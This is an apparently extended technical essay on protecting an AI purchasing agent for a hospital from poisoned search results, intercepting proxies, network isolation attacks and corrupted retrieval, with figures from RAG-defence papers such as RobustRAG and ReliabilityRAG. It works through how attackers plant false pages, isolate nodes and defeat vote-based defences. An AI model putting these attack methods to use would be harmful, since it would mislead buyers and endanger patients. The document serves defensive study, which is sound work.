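A false certificate creates a split view, because the victim sees one key for the certifier's site and everyone else sees another. The certifier has no reason to notice, since it never views its site through the victim's connection. Certificate Transparency addresses this by having certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs. The main browsers reject publicly trusted certificates that lack proof of submission, and the certifier can watch the logs for certificates it didn't request and have them revoked. Many of the libraries that agents use to fetch pages don't check for this proof, so an engineer should find out whether the agent's library does.

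The log's operator could be dishonest too, so the design lets readers check the log. The log computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each certificate, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. It signs this final fingerprint along with the number of entries. Changing any certificate would change the final fingerprint. To prove that a log of four certificates contains the third, the operator needs to supply only the fingerprint of the fourth and the combined fingerprint of the first two. For a billion certificates, the proof takes about 30 fingerprints. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

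A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing the victim one that contains the false certificate and the certifier one that doesn't. Each log would pass every check on its own. Two different signed fingerprints for the same number of entries would prove that the operator cheated, but the victim and the certifier can discover the mismatch only by comparing what they received, which a fully isolated agent cannot do.

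Few of the registers a purchasing agent uses have a public log. The hospital could get part of the benefit by saving a fingerprint of each record it relies on and comparing it with the fingerprints saved by other hospitals that looked up the same supplier. Like the certificate logs, this would detect a split view but not prevent one, and the gloves might already be on their way by the time the hospital finds out.

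### Proxies and gateways that end the encryption

TLS protects traffic between the two ends of a connection, but the far end isn't always the site the agent meant to reach. An office proxy that inspects encrypted traffic generates a substitute certificate for each site, signed by an authority that the IT department has installed on the organisation's machines. The agent accepts the certificate because its machine trusts that authority. The proxy opens a second connection to the real site and can read or change everything that passes between the agent and the site.

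The protections for public certificates don't cover these substitutes. The CA/Browser Forum's rules don't apply to authorities that organisations run only for internal purposes, and browsers don't normally require log entries for certificates from a locally installed authority. The agent never sees the real site's certificate, so it relies on the proxy to check that certificate. An engineer should therefore repeat the tests with expired and mismatched certificates through the proxy.

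An API gateway forwards requests from software to tools or models, and often adds passwords, spending limits and logs. It doesn't need a substitute certificate, because the agent connects to it deliberately. If the gateway sits between the agent's software and the model, it handles every document the model reads and every action it returns. Someone who controlled the gateway could change an order for 5,000 pairs of gloves to 50,000, and the connections on both sides of it would still be properly encrypted.

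A CDN normally ends the encrypted connection on a website's behalf, so it can read or alter pages before they reach the reader. Either Cloudflare or Akamai was probably in this position for about half of the popular sites in Chen and colleagues' sample.

To detect an office proxy, an engineer can compare the certificate the agent receives for a site with the one a machine outside the hospital receives. If the hospital's own certificate authority signed the one the agent received, a proxy is decrypting the traffic. Gateways are harder to detect from outside, but the agent's settings show their addresses as the ones it uses for its model and tools. The IT department can exempt a few critical sites, such as the certifier's, from decryption. Having the certifier sign each record is better still, because the agent can then check the signature no matter how many intermediaries handled the file.

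### What a secure connection can't establish

The fraudulent glove supplier can also sign its DNS records, host its site on a network with valid route records and obtain a certificate for its own name. Checks from every vantage point will correctly show that the supplier's page arrived unaltered, even though its claims are false.

A basic certificate shows only that the applicant controlled a domain name, not that the applicant is honest or is the organisation the name suggests. The page that appeared to belong to the certifier could have a valid certificate for a domain name one letter different from the real one. The purchasing software should therefore store the exact domain names of the certifier's and the regulator's sites rather than let the agent take them from search results.

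Even the right site can be wrong or incomplete, and a secure connection doesn't fix that. If the regulator hasn't yet published a recall, the agent will receive a register without it. Encryption also can't stop a search service from leaving out the regulator's warning, because it protects the results from everyone except the service itself.

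## Choose sources that do not fail together

A secure connection doesn't show whether the source at the other end is honest, so the hospital also has to decide which sources its agent should use. Designers of peer-to-peer networks have worked on a similar problem for two decades. A node has to pick a few neighbours from thousands of unknown nodes, many of which one attacker may control. Most of the designers' methods also apply to agents, but a Bitcoin node can tell which neighbour is right, and an agent usually can't.

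### How a Bitcoin node chooses its neighbours

Bitcoin nodes keep copies of a shared record of payments and pass new entries to one another. *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) describes how each node at the time opened eight outgoing connections and accepted up to 117 from others. If an attacker owned half of the network's addresses and a node picked its eight outgoing connections at random, the attacker would control all eight only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸).

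In practice, isolating a node was much easier, because outsiders could influence the lists it picked from. Heilman and colleagues estimated that an attacker with 4,600 addresses, spread out like those of hijacked home computers, could isolate a node at least 85% of the time, even if its lists started out full of honest entries. In tests on their own live nodes, 400 addresses were enough.

One remedy was for nodes to choose addresses at random. Nodes used to prefer addresses they had contacted recently, which favoured an attacker who kept its own addresses fresh. According to Heilman's *Bitcoin network partitioning & network-level privacy attacks* (2019), Bitcoin's developers removed this preference.

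Another remedy was to test an old address before replacing it. A node keeps one list of addresses it has only heard about and another of addresses it has connected to. Anyone can fill the first list with invented addresses, so the developers concentrated on defending the second. Before a new address replaces an old one in the second list, the node checks whether the old one still answers, and keeps it if it does. An attacker therefore can't push out an honest address that is online, no matter how many new ones it announces.

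That protection is weak while the second list is short or full of dead addresses. Every two minutes, the node therefore makes a brief trial connection to an address it has only heard about, and moves it to the second list if a Bitcoin node answers. Heilman estimated that an attacker facing both measures would need around 9,000 addresses. Heilman calculated this before the developers introduced the measures, and knew of no later test against the real network.

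Nodes also make each of the eight connections to a different block of 65,536 neighbouring addresses, because a company's addresses tend to lie in a few such blocks. Heilman describes how some Bitcoin wallets that lacked this rule, and made only three connections, were accidentally isolated around 2015. Chainalysis, a company that analyses Bitcoin payments, was running many nodes, apparently to monitor the network. It had put them all in one block so that each user would connect to it at most once. The wallets instead made all three connections to Chainalysis, whose nodes didn't pass their payments on. One maintainer told Heilman that the wallets had stopped working for a month.

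A block of addresses is only a rough guide to who owns them, since anyone can rent addresses from several hosting companies. Version 31.0 of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, includes a map of which network operator each address belongs to. A node can use the map to spread its connections across operators instead of address blocks, but this option is off by default.

Restarting is dangerous because a node loses its connections and has to choose new ones. Bitcoin Core Academy's *P2P attacks* explains that Bitcoin Core therefore saves the addresses of some of its neighbours and reconnects to them afterwards. For this it uses connections that carry only blocks, the batches in which Bitcoin records payments, because these reveal less about who is connected to whom.

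These defences depend on the node having met honest neighbours before the attacker arrived. Heilman accepts this limit, saying that "if evil shows up first, they just win". In that case, testing old neighbours and reconnecting to them protects the attacker's addresses.

### Neighbours with too many connections

Singh, Ngan and colleagues, in *Eclipse Attacks on Overlay Networks* (2006), looked for attackers by checking how many neighbour lists each node appears in. To surround many victims, an attacker's nodes must appear in far more lists than an ordinary node does, so limiting that number for every node also limits the attack.

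Suppose a network has *N* nodes, a fraction *f* of them hostile, and each honest node keeps a list of *d* neighbours. The honest nodes' lists have *N*(1 − *f*)*d* places in total. If no node may appear in more than *d* lists, hostile nodes can fill at most *Nfd* of them, a share of *f*/(1 − *f*). When a fifth of the nodes are hostile, that share is at most 25%. In a simulated network of 20,000 nodes, a perfectly enforced limit kept the hostile share at 24%, compared with 50% without a limit.

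To enforce the limit without a central authority, each node regularly asks its neighbours which nodes list them as neighbours. An answer is wrong if it is too long or leaves out the node that is asking. The question has to be anonymous, because a hostile neighbour that knew who was asking could return a short list with that node on it. The node therefore sends each question through another node, and repeats it 24 times through different ones in case some of them are hostile too. A neighbour must answer at least half correctly.

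In a simulation with 2,000 nodes, a fifth of them hostile, about 40% of the entries in honest nodes' lists pointed to attackers before the audits began. Within two simulated hours, the share fell below 25%. After ten hours, the audits had wrongly cut about 100 of some 96,000 connections. The audits worked less well when 15% of nodes came and went every hour, because new attackers could gather connections before other nodes had audited them often enough.

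A hospital can run a simpler version on its own logs. In their study of deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of related questions for which the agent retrieves it. The engineers could calculate this every month and look at the pages that come up most often. The certifier's register should come up for every supplier, so high recurrence isn't suspicious in itself. But if a forum thread or an unfamiliar trade directory comes up nearly as often, the engineers should find out who owns it and who can edit it.

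### Isolation still works against newer networks

An Ethereum node opens 16 outgoing connections and accepts 34 incoming ones. *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers isolated nodes after a restart. On a public test network, the strongest version of the attack captured every outgoing connection in 19 of 20 trials. The researchers estimate that an attacker would need 304 addresses on that network and 720 on the main one. In separate tests, they captured all the incoming connections in every trial on the test network, but in only 24 of 40 trials on the main network. They made the attack easier by switching off some address limits on the target nodes, and they simulated hostile entries in Ethereum's official list of nodes instead of corrupting the real list.

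An Ethereum node finds possible neighbours both through other nodes and through the official list. A weaker version of the attack failed in 56 trials because the target kept at least one honest connection. The official list supplied honest connections in 51 of these trials and the node's own table in 13. A second way of finding neighbours often kept the node from being isolated, but every node uses the same official list, so an attacker who corrupts it weakens them all. The researchers propose limiting how many of the list's entries may share an address. Ethereum's developers acknowledged the problem but had not released a final fix when the paper appeared.

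*Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can capture all the connections of a node that accepts no incoming ones. Such nodes made up about 81% of those the researchers observed in the cryptocurrency Monero, and many people had thought them safer because an attacker can't contact them. In an emulated network of 1,200 nodes, the researchers captured all 12 of one such node's connections in 27 minutes. On the real network, they captured all 12 connections of their own new node within eight seconds of starting it, but they had switched off its rule for spreading connections over address groups.

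Monero's existing defences did little in the longer attack. Reconnecting to old neighbours helps only after a restart, and this attack didn't need one. The rule on address groups only raised the cost, since an attacker can rent addresses in a thousand groups. The isolation lasted because no honest node could contact the victim. Monero's developers have proposed limits on how many addresses a node accepts from each neighbour and each address group. Shi and colleagues expect these to slow an attacker but not to stop a persistent one, because the node would still learn about new neighbours only from its current ones. They also point out that an isolated node can't detect its isolation by checking what it sees for consistency.

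Most agents resemble these Monero nodes. A purchasing agent learns of a recall only by querying the sources it already has. The hospital can give it something like an incoming connection by subscribing to the regulator's email recall alerts and having the purchasing software block any supplier named in them. The alerts would arrive even if the agent's search service hid every page about the recall.

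### Applying the defences to an agent

| Defence in a peer-to-peer network | Equivalent for the purchasing agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed connections to trusted nodes | Stored addresses for the certifier's and regulator's registers | Staff must choose them correctly and keep them up to date |
| Random choice among candidates | Open some search results at random | Fails if every result is hostile |
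| Limits per address group | Limits per owner, publishing platform and search index | Ownership can be hard to establish |
| Testing an old neighbour before replacing it | Try the stored register before accepting a new address for it | An attacker may be able to make the old one unavailable |
| Trial connections | Test possible new sources on suppliers the hospital already knows | A hostile source can answer honestly during the test |
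| Reconnecting after a restart | Keep the list of trusted sources outside the agent's memory | A bad source on the list stays there too |

Fixed sources matter more for an agent than for a Bitcoin node because some of an agent's sources carry far more authority than others. Bitcoin Optech's *Eclipse attacks*, a reference page for Bitcoin developers, advises running a node on several network interfaces and keeping secure connections to a few known nodes. Similarly, the hospital would consult the two registers directly on every order, whatever the search returns. Staff should take the stored addresses from a contract or an official letter.

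Random choice is useful for sources that are roughly interchangeable, such as customer reviews or trade directories. Suppose the attacker owns the first three of ten search results and the agent opens three. If it starts at the top, it reads only the attacker's pages. If it picks three at random, the chance that all of them are the attacker's is 1 in 120. There is still a 71% chance that at least one is, so the agent will often have to decide between conflicting pages. Random picks are also somewhat less relevant, because the best pages tend to be near the top.

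Per-source limits should also apply to services that suggest sources. A new Bitcoin node gets its first addresses from several directory servers. Heilman found that most of the honest servers returned 160 addresses, while a malicious one could return 4,000. With five honest servers and one malicious one, the malicious server would have supplied 83% of the node's addresses. Bitcoin's developers then capped the number accepted from each server at 256, which would reduce that share to 24%. An agent that merges results from several search services should take the same number from each, or the service that returns the longest list will dominate the merged results.

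Testing an old source before replacing it protects against false notices that the source has moved. When the agent finds a page announcing that the certifier has moved its register to a new site, the purchasing software should try the stored address first. If the old register still works, the software should keep using it and report the announcement to a buyer. If the old register doesn't respond, a member of staff should telephone the certifier, because the attacker may have caused the outage or taken advantage of it.

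The hospital can test a new source before it needs one. Once a week, the software could check a second trade directory's entries for ten suppliers whose status the hospital has already confirmed. This would reveal a directory that is outdated or carelessly kept, but not one whose only falsified entry is the fraudulent glove supplier's. A Bitcoin trial connection is similarly limited because it shows only that a node is online.

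For an agent, a restart is any event that wipes its memory or changes how it finds information, such as a switch to a new search provider. These events may be frequent. Shi and colleagues counted 56 releases of the Ethereum software Geth in 32 months, and installing one generally requires a restart. Heilman recommends assuming that an attacker can restart a node at will. After any restart, the purchasing software should reload the trusted list from a protected file, look up a few suppliers whose status it already knows, and hold orders until the answers match what it knows.

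### One honest source may not be enough

A Bitcoin node with seven hostile neighbours and one honest one can still find the right version of the payment record. The record is a chain of blocks, each containing the answer to a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but almost none to check. Nodes follow the valid chain that represents the most computing work. If the honest neighbour's chain represents more work than any the other seven offer, the node adopts it, no matter how many neighbours are on each side.

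Bitcoin Core looks for signs of isolation by having a node occasionally open an extra connection and ask for the latest blocks. If the new neighbour has blocks that the others didn't pass on, the node keeps the new connection and drops an existing one. Participants in a Bitcoin Core PR Review Club meeting pointed out that this can't help a node if an attacker controls its whole address list. It does raise the share of the list that an attacker has to control, because each extra connection is another chance to reach an honest node.

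An agent usually has no comparable test, because a false statement that a certificate is valid takes no more effort to write than a true one. When Chen, Ren and colleagues replaced three of ten search results with false sources that cited one another, the 13 models they tested recommended the attacker's product in 37.2% of cases on average. The other seven results were real pages, so the models had honest sources but still had to distinguish them from the false ones.

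Suppose an agent consults five sources, and each has a 20% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. The chance that all five are hostile is:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

If the agent could recognise a correct answer whenever it saw one, it would fail about once in 3,100 cases. If it can only follow the majority, it fails whenever three or more are hostile:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

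That is about once in 17 cases, or 181 times as often. An agent that follows the majority would need 27 independent sources to do as well as one that can check the answers from five, and few glove suppliers have that many independent sources writing about them.

The hospital can narrow this gap by asking for records that the agent can check. If the certifier signs each entry in its register, the agent can reject forgeries and needs only one honest route to get the real entry. Bitcoin's test also lets a node detect that its copy is out of date, because the node can see when another chain contains more work. But the signature on a register entry stays valid after the certificate is withdrawn, so an attacker could keep showing the agent the old entry. To prevent this, the certifier could sign a new statement of each certificate's status every day, and the purchasing software could refuse any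 statement more than a day old. The attacker could then delay an order but couldn't get one approved with an old certificate.

### Five sources behind one index

The calculation for five sources assumes that they fail independently. If the agent finds all five through one search index, whoever controls the index can choose what the agent sees from each of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the index is hostile, and that everything it returns is then hostile too. Otherwise, each source still has its own 20% chance of being hostile.

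| Number of sources | All hostile, if independent | All hostile, if they share the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

With a shared index, the chance of full isolation never falls below 5%, however many sources the agent reads, and going from five sources to ten barely changes it. If the agent finds five sources through each of two unconnected indexes, every source in both groups has to be hostile, and the chance falls to about 0.25% (0.0503²). The 5% is invented, and no hospital will know the true figure for its own search service. But whatever the exact number, a second index helps far more than additional results from the first, as long as the two fail independently.

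Running more searches on the same index doesn't solve the problem either. The deep-research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested kept returning to the same user-written pages, and such pages made up 17–23% of the URLs they retrieved.

Some evidence suggests that using a different search service widens what an agent sees. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined searches by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Their search engines typically returned fewer than 30 results, often concentrated in a few sites, and the preferred sites differed by engine. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared AI search services with traditional ones and found that only 38% of sites appeared in both sets of results. Another 37% appeared only in the AI services' results.

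These figures show that the services return different sites, but the services could still fail together, because two companies can produce quite different lists from the same index. The hospital would have to test whether the services share errors.

A second index also brings more disagreements. With two independent indexes, the chance that at least one is hostile is 9.75%, nearly double the chance with one. The agent is much less likely to see only the attacker's version, but it will more often see two conflicting versions, so the purchasing software needs a rule for handling them.

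## Combine answers so that a few hostile sources cannot decide

When a model reads conflicting sources together, one false page can change how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed having the model read each page separately and then combining its answers by a fixed rule. The method is called RobustRAG, after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. It was the first defence to guarantee, for some questions, that a limited number of hostile passages cannot spoil the answer.

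### How RobustRAG combines answers

Suppose a search returns ten passages. RobustRAG splits them into groups that don't overlap, by default one passage per group. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. RobustRAG then combines the answers in one of three ways.

For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Voting works badly for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different answers. For short answers, the software therefore counts keywords instead. Each keyword counts once per answer, however often a page repeats it. The software discards keywords whose count falls below a threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passages.

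For longer texts, the software combines the answers one word at a time. The model predicts the next word from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. One passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, so a few hostile passages have limited influence. If the top two words have totals that are too close, the software can use the word the model would have written without any passages.

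The keyword version depends heavily on its threshold. By default, a keyword in a short answer must come from at least a fifth of the passages that gave an answer, but the number required is capped at three. If all ten passages give an answer, a keyword needs two of them, so a single hostile passage can't get an invented name through. If only five do, one hostile passage is enough. This is more likely with an obscure supplier, because most retrieved pages will contain nothing useful about it.

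### What the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues certify one question at a time. They start with clean search results and a known correct answer, and assume an attacker adds a fixed number of passages, pushing out the lowest-ranked honest ones. They then work out every answer the system could give. In a vote, the right answer is safe if its lead among the remaining honest passages exceeds the number of hostile ones. When the system combines keywords instead, they list every keyword set that could pass the threshold and generate an answer from each.

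The attacker may know the whole system and write anything in the hostile passages, but cannot control more than the stated number of passages. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic for web search because they treat the search engine as trusted. That assumption fails if the attacker runs the search service.

The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages, using 100 questions from each collection and keyword counting for the short answers.

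| Questions | Accuracy without defence or attack | Accuracy with RobustRAG, no attack | Certified accuracy, one hostile passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Current events, short answer | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| General knowledge, short answer | 57% | 56% | 31% |

A certified accuracy of 69% means that no single hostile passage could have made the system answer those 69% of questions wrongly. The other 31% have no guarantee, but an attack on them might still fail. For Mistral-7B, the certified accuracies were 71%, 38% and 26%. Real attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. On the short current-events questions, false passages succeeded 80% of the time against an undefended Mistral-7B and 15% of the time against the keyword version.

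The guarantee is weaker if the attacker can edit a page that the search already returns, because the edit can also remove one of the best honest passages. In that case, Mistral-7B's certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 71% to 59%. These models are old, and anyone using a newer one would have to measure the rates again, though the arithmetic of the vote doesn't depend on the model.

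### Two, six and ten hostile passages

Suppose the certifier has withdrawn the glove supplier's certificate, and the agent retrieves ten passages about it. At most two are hostile. Of the other eight, seven lead to the right answer, "withdrawn", and one is out of date and leads to "valid". A wrong answer can get at most three votes, whatever the hostile passages contain, so "withdrawn" wins with seven.

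The table repeats the vote with more hostile passages, keeping one outdated page among the honest ones for as long as there are any.

| Hostile passages | Votes for "withdrawn" | Votes for "valid" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | Right |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | Wrong |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Wrong, unanimously |

The vote fails at four hostile passages, before the attacker has half of them, because the outdated page also supports the wrong answer. With six, the attacker would win even if all four honest passages were right. With ten, the agent is fully isolated, but the tally doesn't reveal this and looks more convincing than the honest 7–3. RobustRAG's certified accuracy, as measured by Xiang and colleagues, reached zero when five of ten passages were hostile, so Schlichtkrull is too generous in describing it as working whenever at least one retrieved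 passage is honest.

Passages that don't address the question weaken the vote further. If only two of the eight honest pages mention the certificate, two hostile pages are enough for a tie. The vote works only if honest passages that address the question outnumber hostile ones, and for a little-known supplier they may not.

The hospital can't certify a live answer, because that requires clean passages and the correct answer. But it can apply similar arithmetic by accepting an answer only if the answer's lead is larger than the number of hostile passages the hospital wants to tolerate. Even if every hostile passage voted for the winner, it would still have more honest votes than any other answer. To tolerate two, the software would accept a 7–3 vote and refer a 6–4 vote to a buyer. The engineers should take the number to tolerate from their inventory of who controls the sources. If someone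 could control the whole search index, that number is all ten passages, and even a unanimous vote would fail.

### Methods that followed

Isolation and voting helped less in a later test. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) presents an attack that preserves a document's meaning and tests it against a version of RobustRAG that groups similar answers and takes a majority vote. Attack success fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Also changing the retrieval method and reordering the results lowered it to 21.3%, but made answers 11 times slower.

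*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces passages to keywords or word probabilities. ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each document alone, but uses these answers only to choose documents. A smaller model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the software selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it selects the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the selected documents together.

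They prove that the chosen set is very likely to be free of hostile documents if at most a fifth of the documents are hostile, the contradiction detector makes few errors and the number of documents is large. With a perfect detector, the proof holds as long as fewer than half are hostile. The detector they used was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on one designed to be difficult.

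Shen and colleagues treat search rank as evidence of reliability because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, but Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on it because attackers can manipulate it. For product searches, the evidence favours Xiang and colleagues, since pages that anyone can write ranked first in more than half of the searches Luo and Chen collected.

Two methods from 2026 compare numerical representations of the documents instead of written answers. One of them, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), forms every possible subset of a given size, such as three documents, and turns each subset into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks the subset whose vector is closest to more than half of the others, then averages the documents in that subset.

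This needs more than half of the subsets to contain no hostile document. Ten documents form 120 subsets of three. One hostile document leaves 84 of them clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. The condition therefore also fails in the example where a simple vote succeeds 7–3, since three of the documents there are hostile.

PRA-RAG's guarantee also doesn't directly cover the answer, only how far an attack can move the averaged vector. For Mistral-7B on general-knowledge questions, the limit was about 70 degrees; vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity. For Vicuna-7B, it exceeded 90 degrees in every attack tested. According to the main text, the method doesn't need hostile and honest text to be clearly separate, but the guarantee of a clean choice in an appendix assumes that they are.

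In tests, PRA-RAG did well when one document in eight was hostile, which the paper describes as 20% poisoned. With Mistral-7B on the general-knowledge questions, attack success was 46% without a defence, 9% with RobustRAG and 1% with PRA-RAG. Accuracy under attack was 26% without a defence, 66% with RobustRAG and 62% with PRA-RAG. Across three collections, RobustRAG was more accurate than PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B but less accurate with Vicuna-7B.

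In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a small model that reads it alongside the question. The software subtracts what the documents have in common and removes those that differ most from the majority. They argue that a false claim leaves a trace in this internal state that an attacker can't erase by rewording. Their proof assumes that this trace separates false documents from honest ones and that most documents are honest, and they acknowledge that not every false document will show it. The software has no information about which claims are true, so if six of ten documents were hostile and agreed, it could remove the four honest ones as outliers.

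### Weighting sources by reliability

A vote gives the certifier's register and an anonymous forum post equal weight. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source, such as 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news and 0.40 for user-written pages. A forum post with a similarity of 0.9 then scores 0.36, so any government notice with a similarity above 0.40 outranks it. The weights are assumptions about health information, not measurements. The method depends on labelling each source correctly, and it can't promote a notice that the search left out.

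Weights can change with experience. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises or lowers a source's score according to how its documents performed in earlier answers. This should gradually demote a careless trade directory, but, like trial checks of a new source, it can miss a fraudster who lies about only one supplier.

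### Four defences tested against invented brands

Luo and Chen tried four defences in FORGE, their benchmark of shopping questions. An invented brand appeared on three of the ten pages each model read.

| Defence | Models tested | Effect on the invented brand | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | All 12 | Recommended in 53% of answers instead of 43% | Not measured |
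| Filter by the model's own knowledge | Six open-weight | Removed in about 95% of cases | 62–79% |
| Filter by agreement between pages | All 12 | Removed in 90% of cases | 52–73% |
| Re-ranking by type of site | Six open-weight | Recommended in 42.1% of answers instead of 50.4% | None removed |

Prompting models to distrust unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources raised the error rate of the six closed models by 24 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 40% to 84%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 48% to 80%. The open-weight models' error rate fell by 3 points on average.

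Luo and Chen think the prompt draws attention to a strange name that the model would otherwise have ignored. But in their data, the invented brand appeared on three pages, while about half of the real brands that models recommended appeared on fewer than three, so a model may have preferred the invented brand because it followed the instruction closely. The models also couldn't search again to check the brand. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that a similar prompt reduced attack success in agents that could search again.

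The knowledge filter keeps a brand only if the same model also lists it when prompted without any web pages, so the filter would reject almost every new supplier.

The agreement filter keeps a brand only if at least four of the ten pages mention it, one more than the three pages that Luo and Chen had altered. With a threshold of three, the filter caught the invented brand 2% of the time but discarded 49% of real recommendations. With a threshold of five, it caught the invented brand 91% of the time and discarded 74% of real recommendations. A real defender wouldn't know how many pages the attacker had altered, and an attacker who altered four could get the brand past this filter.

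Re-ranking put pages from established publishers first, commercial sites next, and pages that anyone can write last. This reduced recommendations of the invented brand by 17%. It corrected 219 answers but made 106 others worse, because it sometimes moved an altered page up.

This test may underestimate re-ranking. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages regardless of site, and by their count only about a third of such pages came from sites where anyone can post. Re-ranking therefore often had no basis for demoting the altered page. It might do considerably better against an attacker who can post only on forums.

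### Checking claims against outside evidence

In automated fact-checking, an agent looks for evidence beyond the pages it has already read. Schlichtkrull proposes five steps, in which the agent chooses the claims worth checking, searches for evidence about them, assesses the sources, decides what to believe and explains the decision to its user. The first step limits the work, because the agent can skip claims that matter little.

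In his test of 19 models with misleading documents, Schlichtkrull also gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. With neither, the models relayed 88.6% of the documents on average. The refutation reduced this to 39%, the note about the source to 15%, and the two together to under 5%. The benefit varied between models. With the refutation alone, Llama 3.1 8B relayed 3.3% of the documents and Command R+ relayed 76.7%.

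Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and notes himself, so the test shows that models can use good evidence when they have it, but not that they can find it. All the documents were misleading, so the test can't show whether such notes would make models reject documents that aren't misleading. He reports that the best fact-checking systems judge only 60–65% of real claims correctly, and warns that attackers can plant false evidence for these systems to find.

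One easy way to check a claim is to look it up in a database of claims that people have already checked, which works well because false claims tend to recur. But probably nobody has published a fact-check of a small glove supplier, so the hospital would have to rely on the certifier's and regulator's registers.

Fact-checking needs evidence from honest sources as much as voting does, so it needs its own route to that evidence. If the agent checks a false claim through the attacker's search service, it may only become more confident in that claim.

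### What these defences cost

Most of the methods need extra computation. The table shows roughly how much computation each method does for ten passages, assuming one passage per group for RobustRAG and subsets of three for PRA-RAG.

| Method | Work for ten passages |
|---|---|
| RobustRAG with keywords | Ten short calls to the model and one to write the answer |
| ReliabilityRAG | Ten short calls, 45 comparisons between answers and one final call |
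| PRA-RAG | 120 subsets to compare and one final call |
| RAGSentinel | 11 runs of a small model and one final call |

Xiang and colleagues found RobustRAG 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary retrieval, far less than ten times, because each call handles a short text. Tan and colleagues measured about 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG and 6 for PRA-RAG with eight documents. With 16 documents, PRA-RAG took about 68 seconds, or 11 if the software compared only a sample of the subsets. Even a 68-second delay would be acceptable for a glove order, though not for a chatbot.

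Reading passages separately also prevents the model from combining them. One page may show that certificate 4417 belongs to a certain company, and another that the company trades under the supplier's name. Neither page alone shows whether the supplier is certified. Reading passages in larger groups helps if both pages are in the same group, but each hostile passage can then corrupt a larger share of the votes. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so two hostile passages can corrupt half the votes.

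The loss varies between models. Tan and colleagues found that, without an attack, RobustRAG reduced Vicuna-7B's accuracy on questions that need more than one document from 55% to 44% but left Mistral-7B's about the same. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts. The hospital's software could ask which company holds the certificate and which company owns the supplier's name, then compare the two company numbers itself.

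Refusing to answer also costs money, because a buyer must then check the order. A referral is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong order multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of the check. If worthless gloves would cost the hospital £2,000 and a check takes £20 of staff time, the software should refer any order with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The threshold should be lower if the gloves could harm a patient.

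Attackers can exploit refusals. If the software requires a lead of more than two votes, two hostile pages can block an honest supplier unless at least five honest pages support it. A competitor might find blocking that supplier as useful as winning the order.

A defence that often fails to answer can also look better than it is. In Tan and colleagues' tests on general-knowledge questions, InstructRAG, which is meant to make the model disregard misleading text, cut attack success against Mistral-7B from 46% to 13%, but accuracy under attack stayed at 26%. Comparing defences therefore requires both figures, as well as accuracy when there is no attack.

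The most serious drawback of these methods for a safety check is that they can discard a true report because few sources repeat it. On the day a regulator recalls a brand of gloves, its notice may be the only one of ten pages to mention the recall. If all ten pages gave an answer, RobustRAG's keyword threshold would remove the word "recall", just as it would remove a false claim found on only one page. ReliabilityRAG could also drop the notice. If two hostile pages call the gloves safe and seven pages don't address the question, the largest set of pages without a contradiction is those nine, which excludes the regulator's notice.

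The hospital should therefore keep the certifier's and regulator's registers out of any vote. Voting, like random choice, is better suited to sources of similar standing. If either register lists a problem, the software should hold the order, regardless of what is on the other pages. No other source should be able to stop an order alone, because a single hostile page could then block every supplier the hospital has.

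## Tell independent confirmation from repetition

An agent that takes a vote among pages counts each agreeing page as separate evidence. If five pages take their claim from one supplier's press release, the agent counts one piece of evidence five times. The original observation or document behind a group of reports is their evidence root. Cross-checking helps only when the agreeing pages have different roots.

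Repetition doesn't require an attacker, because honest publishers often copy from one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and missed many matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, syndication or newspapers with the same owner.

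### One author behind two sources

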